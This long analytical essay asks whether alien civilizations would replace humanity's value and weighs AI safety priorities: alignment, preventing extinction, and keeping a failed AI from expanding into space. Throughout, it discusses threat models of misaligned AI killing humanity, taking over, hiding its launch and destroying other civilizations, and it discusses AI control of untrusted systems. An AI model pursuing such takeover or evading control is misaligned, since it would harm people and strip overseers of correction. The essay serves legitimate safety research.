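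People who think other civilizations are likely because they accept the self-indication assumption (SIA) have another reason to expect those civilizations to resemble ours, at least in how they arose. Finnveden points out that when our existence is evidence that life is common, it is mainly evidence that life like ours is common. For example, our existence is good evidence that life can begin with RNA, but little or no evidence that it can begin with silicon. Similarly, our many wars are some evidence that other intelligent species fight wars.

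Finally, there may be moral truths that any sufficiently careful thinker could discover. Other civilizations would then have as good a chance of finding them as we do. To do good with their resources, they would also have to care about what they found, since a civilization could correctly conclude that suffering is bad and go on causing it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues against counting on moral convergence.

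### Reasons to expect much less

Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought that space colonization by others might well be worse than colonization by our descendants. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes their argument that the values we would hold after careful reflection probably depend partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain. Our descendants are likely to share more of both than aliens would. Advanced civilizations will have powerful tools for getting what they want, so even a modest difference in values could lead to a large difference in results.

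The argument that we have no reason to think ourselves special has a weakness. We may be an ordinary civilization, but we judge every civilization by our own values. Suppose a hundred cooks each make their favourite dish and you, one of the cooks, rate them all. Your own dish will probably do very well, even if your cooking is average, because it was made to your taste. Tomasik suspected something like this about compassion. Humans value compassion a lot, and a random species probably values something else more.

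One reply in the discussion of *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming* is that an impartial person shouldn't judge by human taste. If we value something only because humans happen to value it, we should give equal weight to whatever aliens happen to value.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, rejected this kind of impartiality in a 2022 essay. He wants us to care about aliens, including those who don't care about us. But he thinks caring about everyone is itself a human value and doesn't require us to be indifferent between all possible goals. Someone who cares about everyone should still prefer a galaxy settled by a friendly alien society to one that a machine turns into paperclips.

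Soares seems to be right about this. Counting every being's wellbeing equally is different from counting every goal equally. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a species whose great passion is sorting pebbles into correct heaps. On the total view, a happy pebble-sorter counts as much as an equally happy human, but a galaxy full of correct heaps with nobody in it is worth nothing. (If getting what you want is part of wellbeing, the heaps matter to the extent that some pebble-sorter wants them.) Tabarrok fairly objects that it would be "planetism" to care about cows and shrimp but not advanced aliens, but his objection concerns how much aliens' lives count, not how many good lives they would create.

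If only a narrow range of futures is very good, a could be far below v. MacAskill argues that a very good future is fragile, partly because its value may be several factors multiplied together. Suppose there are ten, including how many minds exist, whether they are conscious and how well their lives go. A civilization that gets each factor 80% right achieves only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the possible value. One that gets nine factors perfectly right and the tenth completely wrong achieves nothing.

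But we might miss a narrow target too. If other civilizations hit it one time in a hundred and we would hit it one time in ten, a is a tenth of v. If we would also hit it only one time in a hundred, a equals v, and no value is lost on average if they replace us. A narrow target therefore suggests that a is below v only if we are more likely than others to hit it. That is plausible if our own considered values define the target. If the target is an objective moral truth, it is much less clear why humans would have an advantage.

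### Soares's and Riché's estimates

Soares stresses that his numbers are rough and unstable, but they show how someone could think aliens would be much better than misaligned AI but still a poor replacement for us. He expects aliens to do much better because evolution would have shaped their values in something like the way it shaped ours. He thinks training AI systems to be capable is much less likely to produce values we would recognise.

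He also expects aliens to be conscious more often than AIs. If his current models contain no huge mistakes, he sees only a quarter to a third chance that many advanced alien species are sentient. But he is about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of hundreds of independently produced superintelligent AIs would be conscious.

His most detailed estimates are for a hypothetical in which humanity never builds superintelligence. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens take over our part of the universe, a 30% chance that misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that humans keep control. He counts an outcome as "pretty good" if it is at least as good as filling our galaxies with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022. By his odds, the chance of a pretty good outcome is 85% if humans keep control, but 39% across all three cases. If we assume that misaligned AI never produces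 a pretty good outcome, these odds imply that aliens who have solved alignment do so roughly 40% of the time.

Nearly all of the chance of anything better than "pretty good" comes from humans keeping control. Soares thinks a random alien species would get orders of magnitude less value from our galaxies than humans without superintelligence would, and that those humans would do far worse than humans with an aligned superintelligence. That puts *a* well below 1% of *v*. At 1%, with *q* at 0.64, survival keeps 99.4% of its baseline value, and aligning AI is worth hardly any more than survival. So in Soares's view, an alien takeover is much better than a misaligned AI, but the difference is tiny compared with what we would lose in either case.

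Soares adds that much of the value of alien civilizations might come from their meeting ours. He suspects that a universe in which we trade with strange neighbours would be better than one we have to ourselves, even though we would get fewer galaxies. If so, a galaxy held by aliens is worth less if they replace us than if we are around to meet them.

Riché's *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming* makes a "speculative guess" almost at the other extreme, that other civilizations would produce 95% to 99% as much value as ours per unit of resources. It gives a 50% chance that the true figure is between 90% and 105%, and an 80% chance that it is between 25% and 200%. It argues that we are so uncertain about the far future that any differences we can predict now should shrink towards zero, and that the arguments on each side seem about equally credible.

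In that post's calculations, Riché used a slightly more cautious 90%. With q at 0.84, survival is then worth about a quarter of its baseline value. At 95% it is worth 20%, and at 99% it is worth 17%. When a reader asked whether similarity would reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most one order of magnitude, Riché agreed. That reduction is small compared with our uncertainty about the size of the future.

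Great uncertainty alone seems insufficient to justify an estimate as high as 95%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that other civilizations would produce nothing of value, because they feel nothing or care only about something like pebbles. For the average to reach 97%, they would have to do about 8% better than us in all the other cases. If the chance were 50%, they would have to do nearly twice as well as us the rest of the time. Riché's wider range does allow for others to do twice as well. But someone who takes the case for a narrow, human-shaped target seriously should probably put the average well below 95%. Unless they are nearly certain that Soares is right, they should probably also put it well above his figure. An average of 50% is easy to defend, and survival then keeps 58% to 68% of its value.

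### Other civilizations have to align their AI too

If aliens settle galaxies with the help of advanced AI, as we probably would, they could lose control of it as easily as we could. The galaxies would then go to an AI the aliens never wanted, however good their own values were.

Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He is pessimistic about humanity's chances, but thinks some species will be smarter or better coordinated than we are when they reach our stage. A species with something like a hive mind, for example, might feel no need to race to build AI.

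Let p be the share of other civilizations' territory that aligned AI controls. If civilizations with aligned AI do as much good as we would with aligned AI and the same resources, and misaligned AI produces nothing of value, then a = pv. The table uses the crowded universe from earlier, in which we would get 5 units of resources and q is 0.64. Its last column assumes that our chance of success is also p.

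| Others' success rate (p) | Aligned expansion instead of extinction | Survival, if our chance is the same as theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 67% (Soares's guess) | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 0.2 |

If alignment is hard everywhere, most of our neighbours are misaligned AIs, and they would replace little of the good we would do by succeeding. At a success rate of 10%, aligned expansion from Earth is worth 4.7 units, close to the 5 it would be worth if nobody else ever used our resources. Survival alone is worth less, because we would probably fail at alignment too. Turning a misaligned expansion into an aligned one is worth 5 units in every row, which is 2.8 times as much as survival if every civilization succeeds and about 28 times as much if only one in ten does.

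This also changes the earlier result of −0.7 units for preventing extinction in the crowded universe. That calculation assumed that we had even odds of aligning our AI and that every other civilization was certain to do well. If they also have even odds, our survival is worth 0.9 units. On these assumptions, our survival does good as long as our chance of success is more than 64% of theirs. If two thirds of other species succeed, as Soares guesses, we would need a chance of about 43%.

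Someone more pessimistic than that about humanity can still think our survival is good. If we have a 20% chance of success, our survival is worth −1.1 units when successful aliens do as much good as we would, but 0.8 units when they do only a tenth as much. Soares thinks they would do less than a tenth as much, so he has no reason to welcome our extinction.

Our chances of aligning AI are probably linked to those of other civilizations. If alignment turns out to be easy for us, that is evidence that it is easy in general, and if every method we try fails, other species have probably struggled too. The link isn't perfect, since they may have more time or better institutions, but it makes it hard to argue that we are likely to fail while nearly everyone else succeeds.

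The share of territory under aligned AI can also differ from the share of civilizations that succeed at alignment, because some misaligned AIs may destroy their makers and never expand into space. If two-thirds of civilizations succeed and half of misaligned AIs never expand, aligned AI would hold 80% of the settled territory. Reckless civilizations would gain little territory by launching early, just as we would lose little by waiting.

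### If expansion is bad whoever does it

Some people think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. On the strongest versions of this view, settling the galaxies is bad even if most inhabitants are happy, because more beings will suffer. Both v and a are then negative, and if nobody else would settle our galaxies, it would be better if we didn't either.

Other civilizations weaken that conclusion. If expansion from Earth and expansion by others are both worth −1 per unit, then with q at 0.64, our expansion adds −1 + 0.64 = −0.36. This is about a third of the harm it would do in an empty universe, because much of the suffering would have happened anyway.

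Even a harmful expansion by us is an improvement if others' expansion would be sufficiently worse. Finnveden put the threshold at 1.4 times as bad as ours, using a rounded replaceable share (q) of 70%. The threshold is 1/q, so his more precise 64% gives about 1.56 and Riché's 84% gives 1.19. As q approaches 1, others need to be only slightly worse than us.

It is unclear whether alien civilizations would cause more suffering than ours. Less compassionate aliens might care less about the suffering they cause. But Tomasik notes that civilizations descended from ours might contain more of what we would count as suffering, because their minds would be built more like ours. If Soares is right that many alien species feel nothing, the average harm they do could be much less than ours, even if some are very cruel. DiGiovanni accepts that beings with values unrelated to ours would tend to create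 less of both what we consider bad and what we consider good, but thinks the difference may be small, since great suffering may not require complex values.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz add in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that the universe may already contain suffering our descendants could relieve, which is a reason to want them to exist even on views that prioritize reducing suffering. DiGiovanni thinks we should probably focus on making future lives better if they exist, rather than on changing the probability of extinction in either direction. That advice depends much less on guesses about aliens, because an improvement in how our descendants use each galaxy is worth the same whatever other civilizations would have done with it.

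## Which work on AI safety gains or loses if others would take our place

If other civilizations would put our galaxies to some good use, a misaligned AI that spreads from Earth is worse than extinction, because it keeps them out of those galaxies. In the crowded universe described earlier, the difference is 3.2 units if every other civilization aligns its AI and 1.6 units if half of them do.

Besides keeping humanity alive and making AI aligned, people who work on AI safety could therefore try to make sure that if alignment fails, the AI stays near Earth. That would not improve the far future if we are alone and misaligned AI is worthless. A commenter on *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* noted that preventing pandemics and nuclear war makes it more likely that humans will one day create something that kills every alien civilization, whereas reducing AI risk makes it less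 likely.

### Riché's model

In 2025 Riché put these aims on a single scale. Let S be the chance that Earth produces an expanding civilization of any kind, including one run by a misaligned AI, and let P(A|S) be the chance that it is aligned, given that it expands. Aligned expansion is worth 1 and misaligned expansion is worth 0. If nothing expands from Earth, other civilizations produce C with the resources we would have taken. The expected value is then

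U = S × P(A|S) + (1 − S) × C.

C equals the earlier qa when our resources are set to 1. Riché estimates it with a neutrality ratio, which is the value produced if nothing expands from Earth divided by the expected value if something does. Riché puts the replaceable share at 84%. Multiplying that by 90%, the cautious estimate of how much good others would do, gives a ratio of about 0.75.

In Riché's optimistic case, we have an even chance of aligning AI. Aligned AI always expands, and misaligned AI expands half the time. Out of 100 possible futures, 50 have aligned expansion, 25 have misaligned expansion, and 25 have no expansion. So S is 0.75, P(A|S) is 50/75 ≈ 0.67, and C is 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.5.

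Suppose safety work changes one of those 100 futures. If it turns a misaligned expansion into an aligned one, we gain 1. If it stops the misaligned AI from expanding, we gain 0.5, because others use the space instead. If it prevents an extinction, we gain 0.67 on average from whatever expands but lose the 0.5 that others would have produced, for a net gain of 0.17.

| What the work does | Nobody would replace us (ratio 0) | Others would mostly replace us (ratio 0.75) |
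|---|---|---|
| Prevents extinction (raises S) | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Keeps a misaligned AI from expanding | 0 | 0.50 |
| Makes an expanding AI aligned | 1 | 1 |

These figures assume that each change is equally easy to make. Riché also tried a version in which a probability is hardest to move when it is already close to 0 or 1, which seems more realistic. In that version, with the ratio at 0.75, keeping a misaligned AI from spreading into space was worth 56% as much as alignment, and preventing extinction was worth 14% as much.

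However, the adjustment doesn't account for the fact that only half of the futures contain a misaligned AI to restrain and only three quarters contain an expansion to align. Including this changes the figures to 38% for keeping the AI at home and 19% for preventing extinction. The order stays the same, but the case for restraining failed AI is weaker than it appears in Riché's table.

### What this means for pandemics, nuclear war and AI control

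According to Riché's figures, work that only prevents extinction loses three quarters of its value for the far future. That could matter to funders such as Open Philanthropy, which by Riché's count gave 4.0% of its 2024 grants to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% to risks from advanced AI.

But the discount doesn't reduce the value of saving people who are alive now. In the debate that Tremlett hosted, MacAskill pointed out that the US government values preventing one American death at about $10 million. At that rate, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country by a tenth of a percentage point is worth over $1 trillion to Americans alone. Other participants doubted that a figure meant for small trade-offs applies at this scale. Even a figure 100 times smaller would justify spending a lot on biosecurity, whatever happens to the galaxies.

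People working on AI safety mostly try to raise the chance that Earth produces an aligned expanding civilization, which is 50% in the optimistic case. Riché thinks they should instead try to raise the chance that a civilization from Earth is aligned if it expands, which is 67% in the same case. Preventing a pandemic raises only the first probability, while keeping a misaligned AI from spreading into space raises only the second.

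Most alignment research makes humanity more likely to survive and a misaligned AI less likely to spread through space. The value of AI control, which tries to stop misaligned AI systems from doing damage, depends on how developers use it. They might use it to get useful alignment research out of AI systems they don't trust, and that work keeps its value if others would take our place. They might also use it to stop an early AI that is strong enough to kill everyone but too weak to survive afterwards. That use may be worth less if others would take our place, because it saves humanity but leaves it to build a stronger AI later, which might be misaligned and able to spread.

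Whether stopping the early AI is good for the far future depends on how the next attempt would go. If C is 0.5 and the next AI to expand has a 67% chance of being aligned, stopping the early AI gains 0.17. If the near miss shows that we are unusually bad at alignment, and our chance is really 30%, stopping the early AI loses 0.2. Riché raises the same worry about work on misuse and about pausing AI, but considers it pretty unlikely that any of these would be harmful on balance. The worry seems especially weak for a pause, since the usual reason for pausing is to gain time for alignment. All of this leaves out the eight billion people the early AI would kill.

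### Whether a failed AI would expand

If misaligned AI almost always expands, the new target is nearly the same as the old one. Suppose misaligned AI expands 99% of the time and we have an even chance of aligning AI. The chance that Earth produces an aligned expanding civilization is then 50%, and the chance that whatever expands from Earth is aligned is 50.3%. That difference is too small for anyone to need to change their plans.

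Riché gives several reasons to think the gap is larger. It is easier to destroy humanity than to destroy humanity and survive. An AI might be able to design a pathogen, which is mostly intellectual work, years before robots can run the power stations the AI depends on. Humans may also train AI systems not to care about their own survival or about having large effects on the world. AI systems might also fight each other too fast to think, and destroy themselves by mistake.

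A participant in the debate who posts as finm found it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that left "only charred ruins, without even AI survivors". He put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at much less than 1%. A good reason to agree is that an AI with ambitious long-term goals would want to wait until it could look after itself before attacking. The AIs most likely to attack before then are those that don't care what happens afterwards, or that obey a human who doesn't.

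However, survival doesn't guarantee expansion. In *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact the the relative importance*, the participant who refused to assign more than 90% probability to any detail of an AI catastrophe pointed to scenarios in which no single agent takes over. In some of these, it is unclear whether anything would obstruct alien civilizations. A collection of AI systems that gradually displaces humans might spread across the galaxy or stay where it is.

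Work to stop misaligned AI from expanding is less useful if misaligned AI rarely expands anyway. Preventing all such expansion would add 0.125 to U in the optimistic case, where half of misaligned AIs would otherwise expand, but only about 0.03 if a tenth would. The work is therefore most useful if expansion is likely but still easy to discourage, and nobody knows whether that is the case.

### Whether others align their AI more often than we do

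Riché sets C by assuming that other civilizations succeed at alignment about as often as we do. This assumption matters a lot in the pessimistic case, where our chance of aligning AI is 1%. P(A|S) is then about 2%, and C is only 0.015, because nearly all other civilizations fail too. Keeping a misaligned AI from leaving Earth would do almost no good, since another misaligned AI would probably take the space.

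The results change a lot if success rates differ:

| Our success rate, P(A\|S) | Others' success rate | Preventing extinction | Keeping a misaligned AI from expanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 67% | 10% | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 67% | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 2% | 67% | −0.48 | 0.50 |

People who might call themselves pessimists about AI should therefore differ in how much they care about keeping a failed AI from spreading into space. Those who think humanity is unusually reckless should care most, while those who think alignment is very hard for every civilization should hardly care.

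A neighbour's AI could be hostile rather than useless. If two thirds of other civilizations succeed, and a misaligned AI in the remaining third does as much harm as an aligned one does good, C falls from about 0.5 to 0.22. If only half succeed, C is slightly negative, and it would be better if our own worthless AI kept the others out. But if alien AIs could be that harmful, so could ours. If every misaligned AI does that much harm, stopping ours is worth about 1 even when only half of the others succeed, because we also avoid the harm it would do.

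The choice of decision theory makes an even larger difference. The 84% estimate applies to people who count what their exact copies do. For someone who ignores copies and gives even odds to the empty and crowded universes from earlier, others would recover only about 4% of the value on average. At that ratio, keeping a misaligned AI at home is worth about 0.02 and preventing extinction about 0.64, which nearly restores the usual priorities. The case for restraining failed AI is therefore strong only if we accept SIA, use a decision theory that counts copies, or have some other reason to be very confident that we have neighbours.

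### Whether anyone could make a failed AI stay home

Riché places this work in "Plan B", a small and fairly new area of AI safety that tries to influence what happens if alignment fails. One idea is to first train an AI towards the values we would want it to have if we lost control of it, such as caring little about distant places or the distant future. We could give it more ambitious values once we had made it aligned and willing to accept correction. If we never managed that, it might at least not colonize the galaxies.

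A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast argued that shaping an AI's character could matter even if the AI ends up with goals we don't want. Those goals could still be better or worse, and the AI's character might affect whether it tries to make a deal with us or take over. The guest still expected most of the benefit to come from cases where the AI is aligned with the character its developers intended.

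Finnveden, whom Riché quotes, identifies a serious problem with training AI systems to prefer staying in the solar system in case they take over. Developers will also train these systems not to disempower humans. If an AI disempowers us anyway, that training evidently didn't give us much control over its values, so we shouldn't expect the rest of its training to have worked either.

The argument is weaker if different traits fail for different reasons. An AI could learn to care only about the next few decades and still misunderstand what humans want in that time. Such an AI would also have less reason to seize power, so training it to care only about the near future might help us survive. That seems to be the best practical argument for trying this training, and it doesn't depend on whether aliens would take our place.

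MacAskill's remarks on neglected problems help the case a little. He thinks there is hardly any interest, even latent, in making misaligned AI produce a somewhat better future if it kills us all. He also recalls that work on AI takeover looked intractable a decade ago and became tractable after people spent years on it. If only a handful of people work on restraining failed AI, one more could make a real difference, though perhaps so few do because they can't see how.

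### What the 2025 debate left out

Riché published the model during Existential Choices Debate Week, which the Effective Altruism Forum held in March 2025. Participants voted on whether it is better, on the margin, to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to increase the value of futures where we survive. Many voters in the forum's *Discussion Thread* had trouble with a footnote that defined "our" as all intelligent life from Earth. Under that definition, if an AI killed every human and lived on, that would count as survival. One voter ignored the footnote. Another accepted it and concluded that nearly all work on AI risk is about improving the futures where "we" survive.

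Tremlett wanted a world of non-conscious AI systems to count as extinction. MacAskill draws a similar line in his *Better Futures* essays. His model multiplies our chance of surviving by how well we flourish if we do. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* explains that "not-Surviving" covers anything that soon locks us into a future of nearly zero value, whether everyone dies in a pandemic or a valueless superintelligence takes control.

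That division is sensible if we are alone, but if we have neighbours, it groups together two outcomes that differ by C. The footnote's definition has the opposite problem, because it groups a valueless takeover with the good futures. During the debate, MacAskill also suggested a finer division into four aims: making sure there is a future at all, improving futures that humans control, improving futures that AI controls, and making human control more likely. Keeping a failed AI at home doesn't quite fit any of them, because it deliberately makes a long future for intelligence from Earth less likely.

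Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the *Better Futures* essay on practical steps, recommends delaying large-scale settlement of space, for example through new laws or treaties that make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. It argues that a country or company that grabbed the solar system's resources could become permanently dominant, and that how we divide up the stars could shape the future for a very long time. These reasons concern people, but such rules would also give us time to think about alien neighbours, and we would lose very little by waiting a century. But a misaligned AI that has taken over wouldn't obey a treaty, so the rules would mainly restrain people and the AI systems they still control.

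The philosopher Tyler John disagreed with Riché's claim that other civilizations would do about as much good as ours. John argued that we can steer our own future towards what we judge best, but can't steer an alien civilization's. John expects a spacefaring civilization from Earth to achieve only about a millionth of the possible value by default. If we could raise the chance of achieving 1% of the possible value by one percentage point, that would add a ten-thousandth of the possible value, 100 times as much as preventing extinction would.

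Riché replied that the claim is about how much good each civilization would do on average, not how much we can change. This seems right, because aliens can steer their own futures too, so our ability to steer ours doesn't show that ours will be better. John's argument is a reason to work on alignment and values, which Riché's model also supports. It supports work on survival only if we expect to steer our future better than most other civilizations would steer theirs.

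MacAskill thought we might reasonably expect our civilization's prospects to differ from those of the average alien civilization. If people today can make our future much better or much worse, he argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that the average alien civilization ends up exactly where ours is now, so we should compare our prospects with those of a civilization picked at random. Riché answered that the difference would become large only once we were much surer of the effects of our actions, for example if we were choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI. Some people working on AI today may be fairly close to that position.

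John also asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much the same as letting another civilization take over. Riché said it wouldn't, because another civilization would still have a chance of aligning its own AI. That explains why C is greater than zero, but not how much greater.

*jackva's quick takes* makes a more practical complaint, that few projects predictably serve only one side of the debate and that arguing about extinction in public puts people off. Another participant found it surprisingly hard to name projects that would gain or lose, because a more careful transition to superintelligent AI helps both sides' aims. Restraining failed AI is one of the few clear exceptions, which may be why it hardly came up.

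### Harm to those who will exist anyway

Michael St Jules, an invited guest, cares about making future people happy but sees no value in creating more happy people. He noted that our descendants could use resources that aliens would otherwise use, help the aliens, or get into conflicts with them. MacAskill replied that almost anything we do changes who will be born on Earth, so we can hardly benefit particular future humans. But our actions today don't affect which aliens will exist, he said, so we can benefit particular aliens by leaving them resources.

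This matters to people who count only those who are alive now or who will exist whatever we do. They had no reason to care about the value of empty galaxies, but they should care about aliens who will be there when a misaligned AI arrives. This reason is narrower than C, though, because it covers only aliens who already exist by then and lose their homes, resources or lives. If the AI takes a galaxy that aliens would have settled a million years later, most of the settlers are never born, and on this view they lose nothing.

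### Designing AI to avoid conflict

Tristan Cook, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk report on expanding civilizations, thinks its results matter most for the design of advanced AI. We probably won't see another expanding civilization for hundreds of millions of years, and by then our descendants will know far more about aliens than we do. But some features of the AI we build may be fixed long before that, including its values, decision theory and commitments. Cook suggests designing AI to reduce the chance of conflict with other civilizations, which will presumably also be run by AI.

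An early choice could matter if it commits an AI to how it will act later. Suppose two AIs have each committed never to back down in a dispute, because this commitment usually makes others give way. When they meet, neither can give way, so they fight, even though both would have preferred to divide the territory.

Preventing wars between civilizations does good even if alignment fails. Suppose two civilizations hold 5 units each, and a war would destroy a fifth of everything. If both are aligned, peace saves 2 units. If ours is run by a misaligned AI that produces nothing of value, peace still saves the 1 unit that belongs to the neighbour. Someone who thought only about Earth's future would count 1 unit in the first case and none in the second. However, if other civilizations know that an AI will never fight, they may take what it has.

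Magnus Vinding argues more broadly in *Cosmic AI safety* that much of our impact may come from how we affect civilizations beyond Earth. People who say they care about everyone equally may overlook this because those civilizations are so far away. Vinding thinks this matters especially for AI, since the values we give it may last. Our influence might continue even if we go extinct. Vinding credits Hanson with the idea that civilizations that have each seen us, but have not yet met each other, could use what they know of us to coordinate.

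A commenter agreed that we will influence other civilizations but doubted that we will ever know whether the influence is good. Vinding answered that the reasons on each side would balance exactly only by a striking coincidence, so even weak evidence should move us a little. The commenter's doubt is reasonable for work on restraining failed AI, which could do good or harm depending on how our neighbours behave. Avoiding war seems safer, because a war that destroys resources is bad for nearly everyone. Vinding admits that how to improve our influence is very much an open question, and mostly recommends more research.

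### The argument from evidential cooperation

Preventing a misaligned AI from spreading into space could also be a form of evidential cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld developed this idea in 2017, arguing that if we respect values we don't share, that is evidence that civilizations elsewhere respect ours. Whether containing the AI for this reason is worthwhile depends on the size of the expected gains and losses.

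Suppose there are two kinds of civilization, which value different things, and each has a neighbour of the other kind. A civilization can give up 1 unit of what it values to build an AI that stays home if alignment fails. This gives the neighbour 3 units of what the neighbour values.

A civilization that follows causal decision theory won't restrain itself, because it would lose 1 unit and the benefit would go to someone whose values it doesn't share. One that follows evidential decision theory may well do so, because if all the civilizations choose alike, each loses 1 unit and gets 3 from its own neighbour's restraint, for a net gain of 2.

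The result depends on how closely our choices are linked to those of others. If giving up one unit raises the chance that others do the same for us by only 20 percentage points, we expect to get back 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units, which is less than we gave up. With these numbers, we break even only if the chance rises by about 33 points. Nobody knows how strongly our choices are linked to those of civilizations with quite different minds. The argument is therefore most convincing for restraint that requires us to give up very little, such as training an AI to stay home if alignment fails, when we could remove the restriction if alignment succeeds.

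Links of this kind also complicate Riché's model, which treats C as fixed whatever we do. Riché guesses that including them would add a lot of complexity without changing the conclusions much. A rough check supports this. Suppose that whenever we improve our own chances, every other civilization's chances improve by the same amount. In the optimistic case, counting only the space we would have taken, aligning an expanding AI is then worth 1.25 instead of 1, because some of the civilizations that might replace us become aligned as well. The value of keeping a misaligned AI at home rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, because fewer of our possible replacements are misaligned. Keeping it at home is still worth about half as much as aligning it.

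## What quiet civilizations change

Hanson and colleagues call aliens quiet if they fail to do at least one of three things: expand fast, last long, or visibly change the space they control. This is broader than the sense used so far, in which a quiet civilization doesn't expand at all, and it covers civilizations that would affect our prospects in different ways. A civilization that we can't see might control every galaxy within our reach, or it might have died out a billion years ago.

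The table compares four kinds of quiet civilization, assuming that no visibly expanding civilizations are around. As before, R is the resources we would take, and q is the share of R that others would take if we never expanded.

| What the civilizations do | R | q | What an expanding misaligned AI could do to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home and claim nothing | Nearly everything | Near 0 | Destroy them |
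| Wait, and plan to use resources later | Little, if they can defend their claims | Near 1 | Take what they are saving, if their defences fail |
| Watch, and enforce limits | Whatever they allow | Unclear, since they might use our region or keep it wild | Perhaps nothing, if they stop it |
| Died | Nearly everything | Near 0 | Nothing |

### Civilizations that stay home

A civilization might never need more than its own star. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that if computing takes less energy as the universe cools, the mass of the Earth could eventually power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. They think civilizations that stay near their own star might be common but, like Hanson, doubt that this explains why we haven't detected any.

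Civilizations that never leave their home star would hardly reduce our endowment. If each of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's estimate contained one, they would occupy about two in every trillion of the 10²² stars within reach. They also wouldn't take the other stars if we went extinct, so q stays close to zero.

Quiet civilizations do change how misaligned AI compares with extinction. If we are alone and a future under misaligned AI has no value, the two are equally bad for the far future. But if there are civilizations in other galaxies, an expanding AI might take their planets apart for materials, while a pandemic that killed everyone on Earth would not harm them. Let H be the value of all the civilizations such an AI would destroy, and assume that an aligned AI would leave them in peace. Alignment is then worth R(v − m) + H, and misaligned expansion is worse than extinction by H − Rm.

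If value is proportional to resources, H adds only two parts in a trillion to the stakes of alignment. If a civilization's value is instead the square root of the number of stars it uses, an aligned civilization with all 10²² stars is worth 10¹¹ and the 20 billion small ones are together worth 2 × 10¹⁰, so destroying them would add 20% to the stakes. Even people who accept the first calculation might hesitate to treat the loss of 20 billion inhabited worlds as negligible.

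*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes using existing transmitters, such as those of NASA's Deep Space Network, to warn other civilizations. But the message helps them very little if they can see the AI's launch for themselves. Suppose we send it ten years before a misaligned AI leaves at 80% of light speed. A civilization 1,000 light years away would get the message 260 years before the AI arrived, but it could see the launch 250 years before, so the message would add only ten years of warning and an explanation.

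It would add much more if the AI hid its launch. Armstrong gives a reason for the temporary hiding that Ord described in *Hidden universal expansion*. With a century's warning, the inhabitants of a threatened planet might rush to build AI, launch escape ships and develop weapons as they fled. A civilization that hides for this reason is quiet only until it has surrounded everyone else, so we should count it as a rival.

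### How many quiet neighbours there could be

If Hanson and colleagues are right that expanding civilizations explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history, there are probably far fewer than 20 billion quiet civilizations. They assume that expanding civilizations grow out of quiet ones. If there are K quiet civilizations for each expanding one, a civilization like ours has a one in K chance of soon starting to expand. Their model limits how common expanding civilizations can be, so quiet ones can be common only if K is very large.

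With their middle estimate of six hard steps, and expansion close to light speed, they find that:

- K must be over 1,000 for us to expect even one quiet civilization that was active at a time and place from which its light could be reaching us now
- it must be over 10,000 for us to expect that one has ever existed in our galaxy before now
- it must be over ten million for us to expect one in our galaxy today, if quiet civilizations last a million years on average

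At half the speed of light, the required ratios are four to eight times smaller. They also fall if quiet civilizations last longer. If they last ten million years, the last figure drops to about a million. But people who are optimistic about humanity tend to assume much lower values of K. In a Twitter poll by one of the paper's authors, the median answer for humanity implied a K of about 2.5. If that is right, we should expect no other civilizations in our galaxy, quiet or otherwise.

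We can also use the ratio to estimate how many quiet civilizations an AI from Earth might destroy. In this model, expanding civilizations eventually divide up all of space, so each one's territory contains about K quiet civilizations on average. If K is 10,000, an AI from Earth could find 10,000 of them, but the chance that anything expands from Earth is only one in 10,000. The expected number destroyed is therefore at most about one, whatever K is. It is probably lower, since some would have died out before the AI arrived and the AI might be aligned.

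All this depends on the disputed claim that we are early. The model also assumes that no hidden civilization controls our region, so we can't use it to estimate the chance that one does.

### Civilizations that wait

Sandberg and colleagues mainly propose that civilizations expand early, claim large regions, and then aestivate, which means sleeping through a hot season. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. The background radiation left over from the Big Bang is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in 1.4 trillion years it will cool to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A civilization that saved its energy until then could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computation with it.

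If this hypothesis is right, other civilizations have already claimed our endowment. It requires that they can keep control of their regions, so R is small and neither an aligned nor a misaligned AI from Earth would get far. If their defences fail, a misaligned AI could do more harm than in any other case. If 100 units are in reach and their owners would eventually do as much good with them as we would, our survival adds nothing. But a misaligned AI that creates nothing of value would destroy 100 units, whereas in an empty universe it would destroy none.

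The physics behind the proposal is doubtful, though. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that it overlooks other places a civilization can put its waste heat. A computer that erases bits must move disorder elsewhere. Sandberg and colleagues assume it must go into the background radiation, so they think a civilization benefits from waiting for the radiation to cool. But the universe is full of hot and cold objects that can absorb disorder at any time, and using them today doesn't reduce what a civilization can gain from the cold later.

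A civilization would have a reason to wait only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up the temperature differences within that matter. Until then, the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to take more. This seems to be a strong objection, since a civilization that followed this reasoning would probably look more like an expanding one than a sleeping one.

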